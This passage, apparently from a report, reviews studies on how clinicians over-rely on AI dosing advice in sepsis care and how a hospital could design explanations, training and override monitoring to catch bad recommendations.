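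Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the effect depended on how hard the task was and how much people like to think things through. A hospital would find it hard to justify withholding a safety warning for this purpose.

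Showing how certain the AI is adds little reading time, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking. A dosing policy could instead show how much evidence an action is based on, such as "doctors gave fluid to 12 similar patients".

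Offering doctors several options, so that they don't fix on one, may not protect them from bad advice. Jacobs and colleagues always showed clinicians five drugs. When the top recommendation was wrong, clinicians chose worse drugs than they did without advice, even though the other four options were still reasonable. A list without a highlighted favourite might work better, but the researchers didn't test one. Lists also take time to read, and in the AI Clinician study, doctors found cases harder when they saw a chart of alternatives.

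Developers can also tell doctors where the AI tends to fail. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants saw how accurate an AI was on each type of case. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. These results don't isolate the effect of showing people the AI's accuracy, but they suggest that people need some skill at the task to use that information.

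*Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an early report on the antidepressant experiment, warned that stating an AI's limits may not be enough. Participants rated wrong advice as less helpful but still made worse choices after seeing it. A specific warning takes only seconds to read and is more likely to help than a general one. A doctor who reads "This policy can miss fluid losses that nobody recorded" knows what to check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" would appear beside every recommendation and doctors would stop reading it.

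Training doctors on the AI's errors would give them the feedback that most experiments lacked. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review told clinicians how well they were using the AI. One study taught clinicians about AI, which didn't change their trust in it. Practice with feedback looks more promising than a lecture, but patients' outcomes are poor feedback in sepsis, so trainers would need to prepare cases with advice that specialists agree is dangerous. Doctors took 83 seconds per patient in the dosing experiment, so 20 cases would take about half an hour, plus discussion. Some cases should include good advice, or doctors may learn to reject all of it.

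A second opinion can catch errors that one doctor misses, but it uses a colleague's time. In the simulated intensive care room, doctors wanted a second opinion in 36% of the cases where the advice was safe. At that rate, doctors in the 20-patient unit would make about 43 requests a day even if all the advice were safe. A hospital could limit requests to cases where the advised dose is far from the usual one, and would need someone senior available at night.

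Software might filter out some bad advice before people see it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, report that people and AI can perform better together when a second model hides the first one's poor predictions. Doctors then don't have to judge those predictions, but they lose any good advice that the second model hides by mistake. If both models learned from the same records, they may also share blind spots.

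### What to watch once a policy is in use

A hospital should count overrides separately for each type of case. Suppose that doctors override 80 of the made-up policy's 1,000 recommendations:

| Patient, according to the record | Recommendation | Times given | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wait | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| Low pressure and dry | Fluid | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Low pressure and fluid-overloaded | Vasopressor | 80 | 4 (5%) |
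| Normal pressure and fluid-overloaded | Wait | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The overall rate of 8% looks harmless, but three-quarters of the overrides concern fluid for patients whom the record describes as dry. The next step is to find out why. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish five reasons for an override:

- The doctor knows something that is missing from the record, such as signs of fluid in the lungs.
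- The doctor has the same information but disagrees about the treatment.
- The doctor agrees but lacks the time, staff or equipment to act now.
- A hospital rule requires something else.
- The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the treatment.

Only the second reason reflects a real disagreement about treatment. Singh and colleagues have not yet validated these categories, and the record rarely makes the reason obvious. Doctors can pick a reason from a short menu in seconds, though busy doctors may choose whatever is at the top.

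An override doesn't prove that the policy or the doctor made a mistake. Suppose the policy recommends fluid and a doctor gives a vasopressor. According to the policy's Q-values, the vasopressor is the better choice if the chance of fluid overload is above 14%, and an examination may show that it is. Fluid was still the best action for the patient described in the record. If the patient is actually short of fluid, the override loses 8 points, but the patient may recover anyway, and nobody will see what fluid would have done.

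Developers should therefore be careful about retraining a policy on overrides. Singh and colleagues give the example of a recommended heart failure drug that 35 of 50 doctors decline to start because they doubt their ability to manage it. A system that treated those overrides as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, even though the doctors needed support in using it.

A hospital that investigates only overrides will miss bad advice that everyone accepts. It should also review a random sample of accepted recommendations and any that were followed by a specific harm, such as breathing trouble within hours of receiving fluid. Simply comparing death rates after accepted and overridden advice would be misleading, because doctors may override more often when patients are very ill.

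Better decisions don't guarantee better outcomes, so the hospital has to measure both. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, in a randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

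Doctors may also gradually start accepting all of the policy's advice. A rising acceptance rate could mean that they have learned the policy is reliable or that they have stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital could repeat the training cases every few months and see whether staff still reject the dangerous advice. It should do the same after each update to the policy, since habits learned with the old version may not suit the new one. How quickly this happens is unclear, because only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and it lasted two weeks.
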